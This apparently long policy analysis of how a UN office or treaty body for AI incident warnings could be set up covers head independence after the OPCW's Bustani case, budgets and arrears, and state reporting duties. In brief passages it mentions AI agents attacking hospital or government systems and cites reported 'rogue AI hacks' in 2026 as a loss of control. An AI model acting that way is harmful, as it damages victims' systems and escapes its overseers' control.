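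In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, 5 against, and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so it failed. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, which voted on 22 April to dismiss Bustani immediately, by 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against.

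A difference between the two voting rules decided the outcome. In the Council, abstaining had the same effect as voting no. In the Conference, the motion needed two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and abstentions did not count. Bustani had warned governments about this three weeks earlier. The 48 votes for the motion were 87% of the votes counted but came from a third of the 145 member states. Under the Council's rule, the motion would have needed 97 votes. If 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted no, Bustani would have kept his job.

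The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, defended the motion the day before the vote, arguing in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (Mahley, 2002) that no organization can survive if its management loses the support of its members. He also read out part of a private message of 5 April, in which Bustani was apparently prepared to appoint an American, "freely chosen by the United States", as his deputy if that made the special session unnecessary. The United States refused. If the message was genuine, Bustani had offered a member state the choice of his deputy to save his own post, and no clause against outside instructions would have prevented him from doing so.

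Bustani challenged his dismissal before the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review the dismissal because he was not a staff member and the decision was political. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* in July 2003, holding that ending an appointment early is an administrative act even if the motive is political.

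The judges ruled the dismissal unlawful. They reasoned that if members could end an appointment whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify early removal, they held, but only after the head had defended themselves before an independent and impartial body. The Conference had given Bustani no such procedure, and it gave no reason in its decision beyond a "lack of confidence" in him.

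The Administrative Tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages but not for his job back. When the Tribunal ruled, his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had been in office for almost a year.

### Does a treaty make the head more independent?

The Bustani case is strong evidence against the claim that treaty bodies are always more independent than Secretariat offices. The United States and its allies removed Bustani in about three months, and the court ruling came too late to undo it. Yet the United States needed a public campaign, two votes and the support of 47 other governments. To remove the head of a Secretariat office, it would only have to persuade the Secretary-General, who could let the head's contract lapse without giving reasons in public.

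A determined Secretary-General can also refuse governments' demands. The Charter contains no procedure for dismissing a Secretary-General, and governments have never done so, though Trygve Lie resigned in 1952 after the Soviet Union had stopped dealing with him. An office under a strong Secretary-General could therefore be safer than a treaty body whose members tend to abstain. But that protection would last only while the Secretary-General stayed in the post and was willing to use up goodwill defending the office. A treaty can protect the head for longer if it includes a removal rule, which the OPCW's treaty does not.

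### Clauses for an AI warning body

A fixed, non-renewable term would free the head from needing to please governments to be reappointed. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court serves nine years and cannot be re-elected. Six or seven years might be enough for an AI body, since the technology changes quickly. The head should also agree not to seek another international post while in office. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, is a candidate for Secretary-General, and three permanent members of the Security Council opposed him in the November poll, according to ABC News. If the head of a warning body ran for such a post, they would have to judge incidents in countries whose votes they needed.

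Allowing removal only for stated causes would close the gap in the OPCW's rules. The causes could be serious misconduct, inability to do the job, and serious mismanagement confirmed by outside auditors. The last would cover the American complaint about Bustani, if the evidence supported it. An independent panel should hear the head's case first. Dismissal should then need the votes of two-thirds of all members, so that abstentions would no longer make it easier. Clear rules also protect the organization. According to Third World Network, the tribunal that ruled for Bustani later found that the WTO's regulations had allowed Okonjo-Iweala to end two deputies' contracts.

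The head, or at night the senior person on duty, should have the authority to issue warnings without prior clearance. The state and company concerned could have a few hours to correct factual errors, but not to block the warning. Staff would leave out technical details that could help attackers. Afterwards, the body should publish its reasons and correct any mistakes, because a false alarm could cost a company a great deal and the body's immunity would make it hard for the company to sue.

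**Rules on ties to AI companies** are necessary because many people who understand the most advanced systems have worked for the companies that build them. Guterres said in November that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from companies, but an employee who owns shares in one or hopes to work there may favour it without being told to. Staff should declare such interests, sell shares in AI companies and stay out of cases about a recent employer. A one-year wait before joining an AI company would be reasonable if the body paid staff during it. A much longer ban would put off the experts the body needs.

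A Secretariat office could also have most of these protections. In 1994 the General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services, the UN's internal auditor and investigator. The Secretary-General appoints its head for a single five-year term and can remove them only for cause. Both decisions need the Assembly's approval. The Assembly receives the office's reports unedited, with any comments from the Secretary-General in a separate document. Governments could give an AI incident desk the same terms in its founding resolution, although a later resolution could take them away.

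Governments can restrain a warning body through its budget, its mandate, its audits and their choice of the next head, without controlling individual warnings. They have accepted such independence when they expected to benefit. The United States pressed for the oversight office because it wanted someone to investigate how the UN spent its money. In 2005, two years after China's late reporting of SARS had put other countries at risk, WHO's members gave the director-general the power to declare emergencies. The International Criminal Court partly supports sceptics who object that governments will not fund a body they cannot restrain. Its prosecutor has strong protection, and the United States, China and Russia have all stayed out.

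Most governments are likely to receive far more AI warnings than are issued about them, so they have a similar reason to agree. The United States and China have less reason, because many of the warnings would concern their companies. They might ask for a narrower definition of a serious incident or more time to comment on a draft. Founders could accept both and still have a useful warning service, but the service would not be useful if either country could veto what the body publishes.

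## Who sets and pays the budget

Governments can refuse to pay for a body even if they cannot stop it from issuing warnings. All 193 UN member states decide the budget of a Secretariat office, and each owes a share. The states that have joined a treaty organization decide its budget. Neither arrangement guarantees a steady income. In July 2026 the UN expected to run out of cash within two months, and WHO had already lost its largest contributor.

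### What each UN member owes

Under Article 17 of the Charter, the General Assembly approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members. Every three years the Assembly revises the scale of assessments, which sets each state's percentage share. The formula starts from national income, and the largest shares are 22% for the United States, 20% for China and 6.9% for Japan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Shares are capped at 22%, and the smallest is 0.001%.

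A state owes its percentage of the whole budget, including the parts it opposed. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs of two peacekeeping operations were UN expenses under Article 17, although the Soviet Union and France had objected to paying. By the same reasoning, the United States owes 22% of ODET's regular-budget costs even if it opposes the UN's work on AI.

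The penalty for not paying is weak. Under Article 19, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception if the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control. Small countries have lost their votes this way, but when the Soviet Union passed the limit in 1964, the Assembly avoided formal votes for almost a whole session rather than enforce the rule. The penalty also doesn't affect a permanent member's veto in the Security Council.

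A large contributor can withhold a lot of money before it risks anything. The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026), but in February 2026 it could still demand a recorded vote on the members of the Scientific Panel on AI and vote against them.

### How the Assembly set the 2026 budget

In May 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres initially requested $3.715 billion for the United Nations' 2026 regular budget. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ) and the General Assembly's Fifth Committee review the budget, and a committee of 34 governments examines the work plans, according to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025).

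In September 2025, Guterres replaced his proposed 2026 budget with a much smaller one. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) proposed $3.238 billion and 18.8% fewer posts than in 2025. The Fifth Committee worked on the proposal until 30 December, when the Assembly adopted a budget of $3.45 billion without a vote. According to IISD, that was $270 million less than the 2025 budget of $3.72 billion.

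The approved budget fell by about 7%, although many accounts describe a 15% cut. The 15% figure compares the September proposal with a later 2025 total of $3.81 billion and leaves out adjustments for inflation and exchange rates. The loss of staff was more severe than either percentage suggests. By October 2026 the Secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

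Delegates decide on individual jobs as well as the budget total. The Fifth Committee's draft resolution, *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (United Nations, 2025), saves one desktop publishing assistant's job in the Russian translation service, cuts a further $3.8 million from staff travel, and denies the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) a junior programme officer.

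ODET had asked for that post as part of a modest expansion. The May proposal would have given the office $1,898,500 and nine posts, up from six. The September version cut those figures to $1,611,800 and eight posts, and reduced the travel budget from $133,100 to $38,100. It also abolished the office's only administrative assistant post, whose work the remaining staff would share. Without the junior officer, ODET would have seven posts.

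ODET's request was only 0.7% below the Secretariat's updated figure for 2025, $1,623,200. It fared fairly well in a very bad year, and there is no sign in the figures that governments hostile to the UN's AI work singled it out. But seven people could not run a warning service around the clock on top of their existing work.

Guterres has proposed a budget of $3.3 billion for 2027. Global Issues reports this as a cut of $40.8 million, or 1.2%, from the approved 2026 level. Cutting that amount from the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion would leave $3.41 billion, so the comparison must exclude some of the 2026 money. The proposal would also downgrade 14 senior posts and move more jobs to cheaper cities, especially Nairobi.

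An incident desk would have to compete for scarce funds. In the 2026 draft resolution, delegates again asked the Secretary-General to absorb the cost of new mandates where appropriate, so the desk's supporters need to know in advance which ODET activity they would give up.

### An approved budget without the cash

Budget approval allows the Secretariat to spend money, but it can only spend what governments have paid. At the start of 2025 the UN had a cash deficit of $135 million, and members still owed $760 million from earlier years. The Secretariat restricted spending and hiring from January, and by March it aimed to hold back about $600 million, or 17% of the budget.

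When cash is short, the Secretary-General has to decide which posts stay vacant, so the Fifth Committee's decisions about individual posts set only an upper limit on staffing. If an incident desk had six duty staff and lost 17% of its money, it would lose one of them. The other five could barely cover every night and weekend, and one resignation during a hiring freeze would leave gaps.

Arrears rose to about $1.57 billion by the end of 2025. In July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget had no cash beyond August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). By then, only 119 of the 193 members had paid that year's dues, and China still owed about $430 million, The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026) reported.

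An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, even if the money was unspent because members had never paid it. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so the UN now returns unspent money only when it has the cash. Without the change, it would have had to give back $420 million in January 2027.

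The immediate danger passed in September, when the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget. By 30 September American arrears to that budget had fallen to $1.31 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October an Indian diplomat said that members owed a total of $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier (*India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The United States therefore owed about nine-tenths of the total.

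The American government has used its payments to bargain. It demanded sweeping reforms in return for continued support, and some Republicans in Congress objected to the September payment because they wanted stricter conditions. The American delegate praised the smaller 2026 budget after the Assembly adopted it.

It is hard to tell how much the pressure achieved. China and Japan also welcomed the reforms, and the UN had been short of cash since at least 2019. The American arrears probably made the cuts faster and deeper, but a majority of members would have had some reason to economize anyway. A government can weaken an office by paying late, without admitting that it wants to. China's payments, which Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) describes as "extremely late", have also caused shortages.

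### Budgets in treaty organizations

The General Assembly has little power over a treaty organization's budget, which the organization's own members decide. Article 17(3) of the UN Charter lets the Assembly examine the administrative budgets of specialized agencies and make recommendations, which the agencies may ignore. The IAEA's agreement with the UN gives the Assembly a similar right to comment.

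| | Secretariat office | WHO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Secretary-General | Director-general | Director general |
| Who reviews | ACABQ, then the Fifth Committee | Executive Board | Board of Governors, which submits the budget |
| Who approves | General Assembly, by two-thirds | World Health Assembly, by two-thirds | General Conference, by two-thirds |
| Who owes assessed contributions | All UN members | WHO members | IAEA members |

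The amount of the IAEA's budget must be approved by two-thirds of members present and voting, first in the Board and then in the General Conference. If the Conference rejects the budget, it can only return it to the Board with recommendations. When all 35 Board members vote, 24 must be in favour, so 12 can block a budget. Blocking one in the UN General Assembly would take many more members, so an AI organization with a board like the IAEA's would give each board member more influence over its budget.

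Work on the budget starts months before the General Conference meets in September. Members discussed the secretariat's draft for 2027 at a committee in Vienna on 4 and 5 May 2026, where the EU presented its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026). The General Conference also sets each member's share of the budget, following the UN's principles.

The IAEA's plans for 2025 totaled about €757 million. The regular budget, which members pay through assessed contributions, covered €442 million, or 58%, based on IAEA figures. Most of the rest depended on voluntary contributions, including €128 million for technical help to members and €161 million for operations that the regular budget did not cover and that would go ahead only if donors funded them.

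Assessed contributions pay for most of the IAEA's inspections. An AI body could likewise pay for its duty desk and investigators from assessed contributions, and rely on donors to fund training courses.

Members can still pay late under a treaty. The IAEA also had a cash crisis in 2023, when late contributions made it difficult to plan its work. Its secretariat now urges each government to say by 1 January when it will pay, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget*. As in the General Assembly, a member loses its vote after falling two years behind.

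### Leaving an agency, or underpaying for an office

A treaty organization can lose funding when a member leaves, a risk that a Secretariat office does not face. The United States paid 22% of WHO's assessed contributions before it withdrew in January 2026, but WHO also lost its voluntary contributions, which were much larger. In 2022 and 2023 the United States gave WHO about $1.28 billion, and less than a fifth of that was assessed.

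In May 2025, before the American withdrawal took effect, WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than the $5.3 billion WHO had originally proposed. They also raised their assessed contributions by 20%. The budget was smaller partly because of the American decision and partly because several European governments were cutting aid at the same time.

When Congress approved membership in the World Health Organization in 1948, it allowed withdrawal with a year's notice on condition that the United States paid its dues for the current year. But the United States left with about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. Under WAICO's agreement, departing members also owe what has fallen due, and this rule would be just as hard to enforce against a large country.

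No state can leave a Secretariat office, because the office has no members. A government would have to leave the UN itself. The Charter does not provide for withdrawal, though Indonesia stopped taking part in the UN in January 1965 and came back in September 1966. A permanent member that left would also lose its Security Council veto, which matters far more than its share of a small AI office's cost.

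The American withdrawals of January 2026 illustrate the difference. The President told US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 organizations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the Congressional Research Service. One is the UN Conference on Trade and Development, which is part of the Secretariat. The United States can boycott its meetings and end its donations, but it still owes 22% of the UN regular budget, including the part that pays for the conference's staff.

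The United States can refuse to pay its share of a UN programme's funding, and Congress has for decades required the government to withhold money for certain programmes. But the UN collects a single sum for the regular budget, so the shortage affects the whole Secretariat, not just the programme in dispute. This protects a small AI office from a targeted cut, but a quarrel over Palestinian refugees or peacekeeping can still lead to a hiring freeze there.

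Withdrawing from a treaty organization targets that body more precisely than withholding UN dues does, and it can be final. Unpaid UN dues remain a debt and may be partly paid later, as happened in September 2026. A state that has left an agency owes nothing for future years, so the remaining members have to raise their contributions or shrink the organization.

### A $50 million AI body

Suppose an AI body costs $50 million a year, which is 31 times what ODET requested for 2026 but only about 1.4% of the UN's regular budget. If all UN members join and pay according to the UN scale, a state with a 5% share owes $2.5 million a year.

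If the state with the 22% share does not join, the remaining states account for 78% of the scale, so each share has to rise by a factor of 1/0.78, or about 1.28, to raise the same amount. The state with the 5% share would then pay 6.4%, or about $3.2 million.

China's share would rise to 25.6%, above the UN's 22% ceiling. If the members kept the ceiling, China would pay $11 million and the remaining states would pay $39 million. Those states account for 58% of the original scale, so their shares would rise to about 1.34 times (78/58) their original level.

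| UN share | All members pay | Without the 22% payer | Without the 22% payer, ceiling kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22% | $11.0 million | – | – |
| China, 20% | $10.0 million | $12.8 million | $11.0 million |
| Japan, 6.9% | $3.5 million | $4.4 million | $4.6 million |
| A state with 5% | $2.5 million | $3.2 million | $3.4 million |
| India, 1.1% | $0.55 million | $0.71 million | $0.74 million |

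These sums are small for governments, so members that wanted the body badly enough could afford it without the United States. The state with a 5% share would pay about $700,000 more, far less than one serious attack on a hospital network costs.

The political drawbacks may be greater. Without the United States, China would pay between a fifth and a quarter of the budget, and a late Chinese payment could hold up the whole organization. Finance ministries also dislike automatic increases. The members could leave their contributions unchanged and accept a budget of $39 million, but the founding treaty should then state which work stops first. Otherwise the duty desk might lose staff because every department had to take an equal cut.

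If the United States joins and then fails to pay, the other members' shares do not rise, because the United States still owes its $11 million. The body has to borrow, use its reserves or delay spending. A reserve covering a year's salaries for the duty staff would protect against such a shortfall at low cost, and founders could pay for it in the first budget, when enthusiasm is highest.

### Donations from governments, companies and foundations

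Donations are easier to stop than dues because a donor normally doesn't have to give a year's notice and builds up no debt. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States has ended the vast majority of its voluntary contributions to UN agencies and programmes. Earmarking can also distort the work. A government could fund an AI body's conferences generously and give nothing for investigations, which within a few years would shift the body's work toward conferences.

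Company money is a bigger problem, for WAICO or any other body that may have to warn about its own donors. An AI body should not accept money from a developer for receiving reports, investigating incidents or issuing warnings, even if the gift has no conditions, because staff would still know who paid their salaries. If the body cleared the donor after an incident, other governments would have reason to doubt the result.

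Gifts other than money can cause the same problem. An investigator may need access to a company's model and a lot of computing power to find out what went wrong. If the company provides these as a favour, it can withdraw them during a dispute. The body should pay the normal price for them, or the company should be legally required to provide them.

A foundation's neutrality as a donor depends as much on its assets as on its purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI and held about a quarter of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. A gift from it would create much the same conflict of interest as a gift from OpenAI. Other foundations may own shares in AI companies through ordinary investment funds, so the body should ask about a foundation's holdings before it accepts a grant.

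Money from a foundation without such ties could help at the start, particularly for an interim commission that cannot yet collect dues. But the body could become too dependent on it, as the technology envoy's office was on its two main donors. Once members' dues begin to arrive, limiting each private donor to perhaps 5% of the budget and publishing every gift would reduce that risk.

Companies can also pay through compulsory charges or service fees instead of donations. A company cannot cancel a compulsory charge because it dislikes a decision. An international fund that compensates victims of oil spills, for example, collects compulsory contributions from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea in its member states. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a specialized agency, gets most of its income from fees for services such as international patent applications.

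An AI treaty could require its members to collect a similar levy from large developers. The amount should depend on a company's sales or computing power, not on the number of incidents it reports, because a charge for each report would encourage companies to hide incidents. The levy would have to apply to sales in member countries. If it applied only to companies headquartered there, American developers would pay nothing unless the United States joined.

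## What obliges states to hand over information

An AI body with a secure budget may still learn very little if governments have no legal duty to give it information. That duty normally comes from a treaty the state has accepted or from a Chapter VII decision of the Security Council. The body's legal form does not create it. For example, WHO and UN Tourism are both specialized agencies, but only WHO's members must report dangerous outbreaks within 24 hours. Similarly, the IAEA has inspectors and IOM does not, although both are related organizations.

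As an exception, a state can have a duty to warn others even without a treaty, though this would rarely help an AI body. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned ships, basing this duty on general principles of law. A government that knew an AI agent was attacking hospitals abroad might have a similar duty. But the warning would have no deadline and no designated recipient, and the victim would have to prove that the government knew.

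### Requests from the General Assembly

Under Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only make recommendations on matters outside the UN's own affairs. A resolution creating an incident desk could therefore require UN staff to receive reports day and night, but it could not require any government to submit them, even if every member state voted for it.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a good test of what such requests achieve. In December 1991, after Iraq had built up a large arsenal from imports, the Assembly asked all members to report each year how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons they had imported and exported. More than 90 states reported for 1992. The number peaked at 126 for 2001, two-thirds of the membership at the time, and in recent years has usually been between 40 and 70.

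States can stop reporting without breaking any rule. China stopped for about a decade to protest the United States' reporting of its arms sales to Taiwan. Many smaller states with nothing to declare stopped submitting forms to say so.

The arms register is more useful than the low numbers suggest, because both the exporter and the importer can report a sale. Most of the largest exporters report, and their figures show what non-reporting importers have bought. An AI incident can also involve two countries, the one where the harm occurs and the one where the developer works. But if the United States ignored a voluntary AI register, the loss would be far greater than one state's report, because many major AI developers work there. States also give the arms register figures for the previous year, which are much easier to disclose than an embarrassing failure that has just begun.

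The Assembly can also ask the Secretary-General to investigate. Since 1987 any member state has been able to request an investigation into the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The Security Council encouraged such investigations in 1988, but the Secretary-General can start one without its permission, so no permanent member can veto an investigation. The UN keeps a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance.

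The investigators still need the consent of the state they want to enter. Syria itself asked for an investigation in March 2013 but then disagreed with the UN about which sites to cover, and the team did not reach Damascus until August. In the early 1980s, before the present mechanism existed, Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan refused to admit UN experts looking into similar allegations. The experts interviewed refugees in neighbouring countries instead and could not reach a firm conclusion.

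An AI version of this mechanism would be cheap and would not need a treaty. If an AI agent attacked a government's systems, that government could ask the Secretary-General for a team of forensic specialists from the list. The team would have an advantage over weapons inspectors because much of the evidence would be on the government's own servers, so they could establish how the agent got in without visiting the country where the developer works. They would need the developer's records to find out why the agent attacked and what else it had attacked.

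### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, are the closest existing model for a duty to report AI incidents. National officials should assess an urgent event within 48 hours, and if it may be an international emergency, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.

A state must notify if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. A few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require notification.

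WHO can use news reports, messages from doctors and other unofficial sources without waiting for the government concerned, and then ask the state to verify them. The state has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply, along with whatever information it has. If the state refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

These rules were severely tested at the end of 2019. On 31 December, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health authority's website, not from a notification by China. It asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and received a reply on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. WHO could not send inspectors to check the reply because the regulations give it no right to enter a country.

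The regulations are also unusual in how they come to bind states. States do not have to ratify them. Under Articles 21 and 22 of WHO's constitution, the World Health Assembly can adopt regulations on certain subjects, and these bind every member that does not object in time. The most recent amendments show how this works:

- The World Health Assembly adopted them on 1 June 2024.
- WHO formally notified governments on 19 September 2024, which gave them ten months to object.
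- The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, just before the deadline.
- They took effect on 19 September 2025 for the states that had not objected.

The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee that helps states carry out the regulations but cannot punish anyone.

Because this opt-out rule binds any government that does nothing, it gets a large membership quickly. Not every specialized agency has the power to use such a rule. WHO has it because its founders wrote it into the constitution, which UN Tourism's founders did not do. The drafters of an AI treaty could include it under either of the two treaty forms. The American rejection suggests that the states with the most to report would examine the terms closely before letting themselves be bound.

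### What IAEA members have actually agreed to

A state does not accept nuclear inspections simply by joining the IAEA. Under Article VIII of the Statute, a member should provide information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", so each government decides what to share, even if it wants to hide something. Stricter duties come from separate agreements.

| What the state has accepted | What it must provide |
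|---|---|
| IAEA membership alone | Information it considers helpful |
| An agreement on particular facilities or material | Records of those items and access to them |
| A comprehensive safeguards agreement | A declaration of all its nuclear material, regular accounts and routine inspections |
| An Additional Protocol as well | Information on mines, research and equipment, and access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice |

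Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires one from every member without nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but not to that treaty, so inspectors see only certain facilities there. The treaty does not require safeguards in the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China. Their agreements are voluntary, and they can choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. If these five countries asked for similar terms in an AI treaty, the heaviest duties would fall on countries with few leading developers.

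The IAEA's members approved the model for the Additional Protocol in 1997, after it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme near sites that inspectors visited. Each state chooses whether to accept it, and more than 140 have. Acceptance took years, but willing states could move ahead without reopening the older agreements.

Comprehensive agreements also let the IAEA request a special inspection if it decides that a state's information, including its explanations, is inadequate. The two sides should agree on access, but the Board of Governors can declare the matter urgent and require the state to cooperate without delay. The IAEA has hardly ever used this power.

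### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but inspectors never got into the two sites.

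The safeguards agreement obliged North Korea to declare its plutonium, which gave inspectors a figure to compare with their samples. The comparison exposed a false declaration, although the agreement did not secure the access inspectors sought. A compulsory AI report would serve the same purpose by letting investigators compare a developer's account with the victim's logs. The case is also another example of legal duty being separate from membership, since North Korea left the IAEA in 1994 but the agency maintained that the safeguards agreement still applied.

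Inspectors have had no access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. At the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

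In October, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In a November report, his agency made a more modest request, urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

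Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that Iran was not to blame for the gap in monitoring because the attacks had interrupted the inspections. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state outlet PressTV, reports his argument. EconoTimes reports that Iran has also objected to an American offer of rewards for nuclear information.

An attack does not cancel a safeguards agreement, and Iran has obvious reasons to keep inspectors away from anything it wants to hide. But its fear that inspection data could help an attacker choose targets is plausible. A government might have the same fear about an AI body, since an honest report of a weakness in its power grid would be useful to an enemy. Because Iran still has a legal duty, other states can accuse it of breaking a promise and bring the matter to the Board. Reporting to the arms register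 is voluntary, so a state that stops doing it breaks no obligation.

### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days. On 26 September, IAEA members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It entered into force on 27 October because it needed the consent of only three states.

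Negotiators could work this fast partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985, which experts turned into a draft treaty in about four weeks in the summer of 1986. The Soviet Union also supported a treaty, having just suffered the consequences of its silence about Chernobyl. Supporters of an AI treaty could prepare in the same way by agreeing now on voluntary reporting rules that could be turned into a treaty after a serious incident.

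If an accident may send significant amounts of radioactive material across a border, the convention requires a state to notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. It must do so "forthwith" and give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add the likely cause, measurements and weather data as they become available. Each party to the convention names a contact point. States outside the IAEA can join, so here too the duty comes from the convention rather than from IAEA membership.

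The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and it does not define "forthwith" in hours. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak plant in Russia, but Russia denied an accident there and no state ever reported being the source. The amounts were too small to harm people in Europe. The case suggests that a government can ignore even a simple duty to notify when the danger is low and it expects no consequence, and that independent detection matters as much as the duty.

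### Resolution 1540 and the veto

The Security Council can bind all 193 UN members, including those that would never join an AI treaty, because they have agreed under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. To make a Chapter VII decision, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

Security Council Resolution 1540 of April 2004 is the most relevant precedent. It requires all states to have laws to stop terrorists and other private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also set up a committee and called on states to report within six months on what they had done. By April 2006, 129 of the UN's 191 members had reported, and the total has since passed 180.

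That is better than the arms register ever managed, but the comparison is not quite fair, because Resolution 1540 called for one initial report, which a persistent committee could chase for years, while the register asks for a new one every year. It is also unclear whether the request to report was binding, since the Council "decides" that states must pass the laws but only "calls upon" them to report. The International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that whether a resolution binds states depends on its terms and context. A resolution on AI incidents should therefore use the words "decides that all states shall report" and set a deadline.

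The Council could require every state to make its developers report dangerous incidents and to pass the reports on to a named body. That body could be an office in the Secretariat, which would then receive information it normally has no power to demand from states. Governments would not need to ratify anything.

But the Security Council resolution would need nine votes and no veto. A permanent member that disliked the text could let it pass by abstaining, but would then have to obey it. Judging by its recent position, the United States is unlikely to abstain. At the Council's meeting on AI in September 2026, France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the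 NYU Center on International Cooperation. The United States has accepted a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents, so it may object to a universal duty to share information rather than to all sharing.

Even governments that favour reporting may dislike the Security Council imposing it. During the negotiations on resolution 1540, Pakistan objected that fifteen states should not make laws for all the others, though it eventually voted for the text. A duty to report on AI would provoke the same complaint, because the five permanent members could block any later attempt to apply it to them.

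### Getting the facts from companies

A government that has promised to report AI incidents at a private company such as OpenAI can keep that promise only if its own law lets it obtain the facts. This was largely not an issue for the 1986 convention, because the Soviet state owned the reactor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model because private companies own much of the world's chemical industry. Each member must pass laws that require companies to declare certain chemicals to a national authority, which forwards the declarations to the OPCW. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and American companies' declarations reached the OPCW only in 2000, three years late. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by requiring each state to have its reporting law in place before it deposits its ratification.

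Some of these laws already exist for AI. In California, Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's hacking in the summer of 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, regards that as a mistake. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will also affect AI rules in other countries.

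American federal rules have proved easy to remove. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A treaty would make such a reversal harder, though a president could still give notice of withdrawal.

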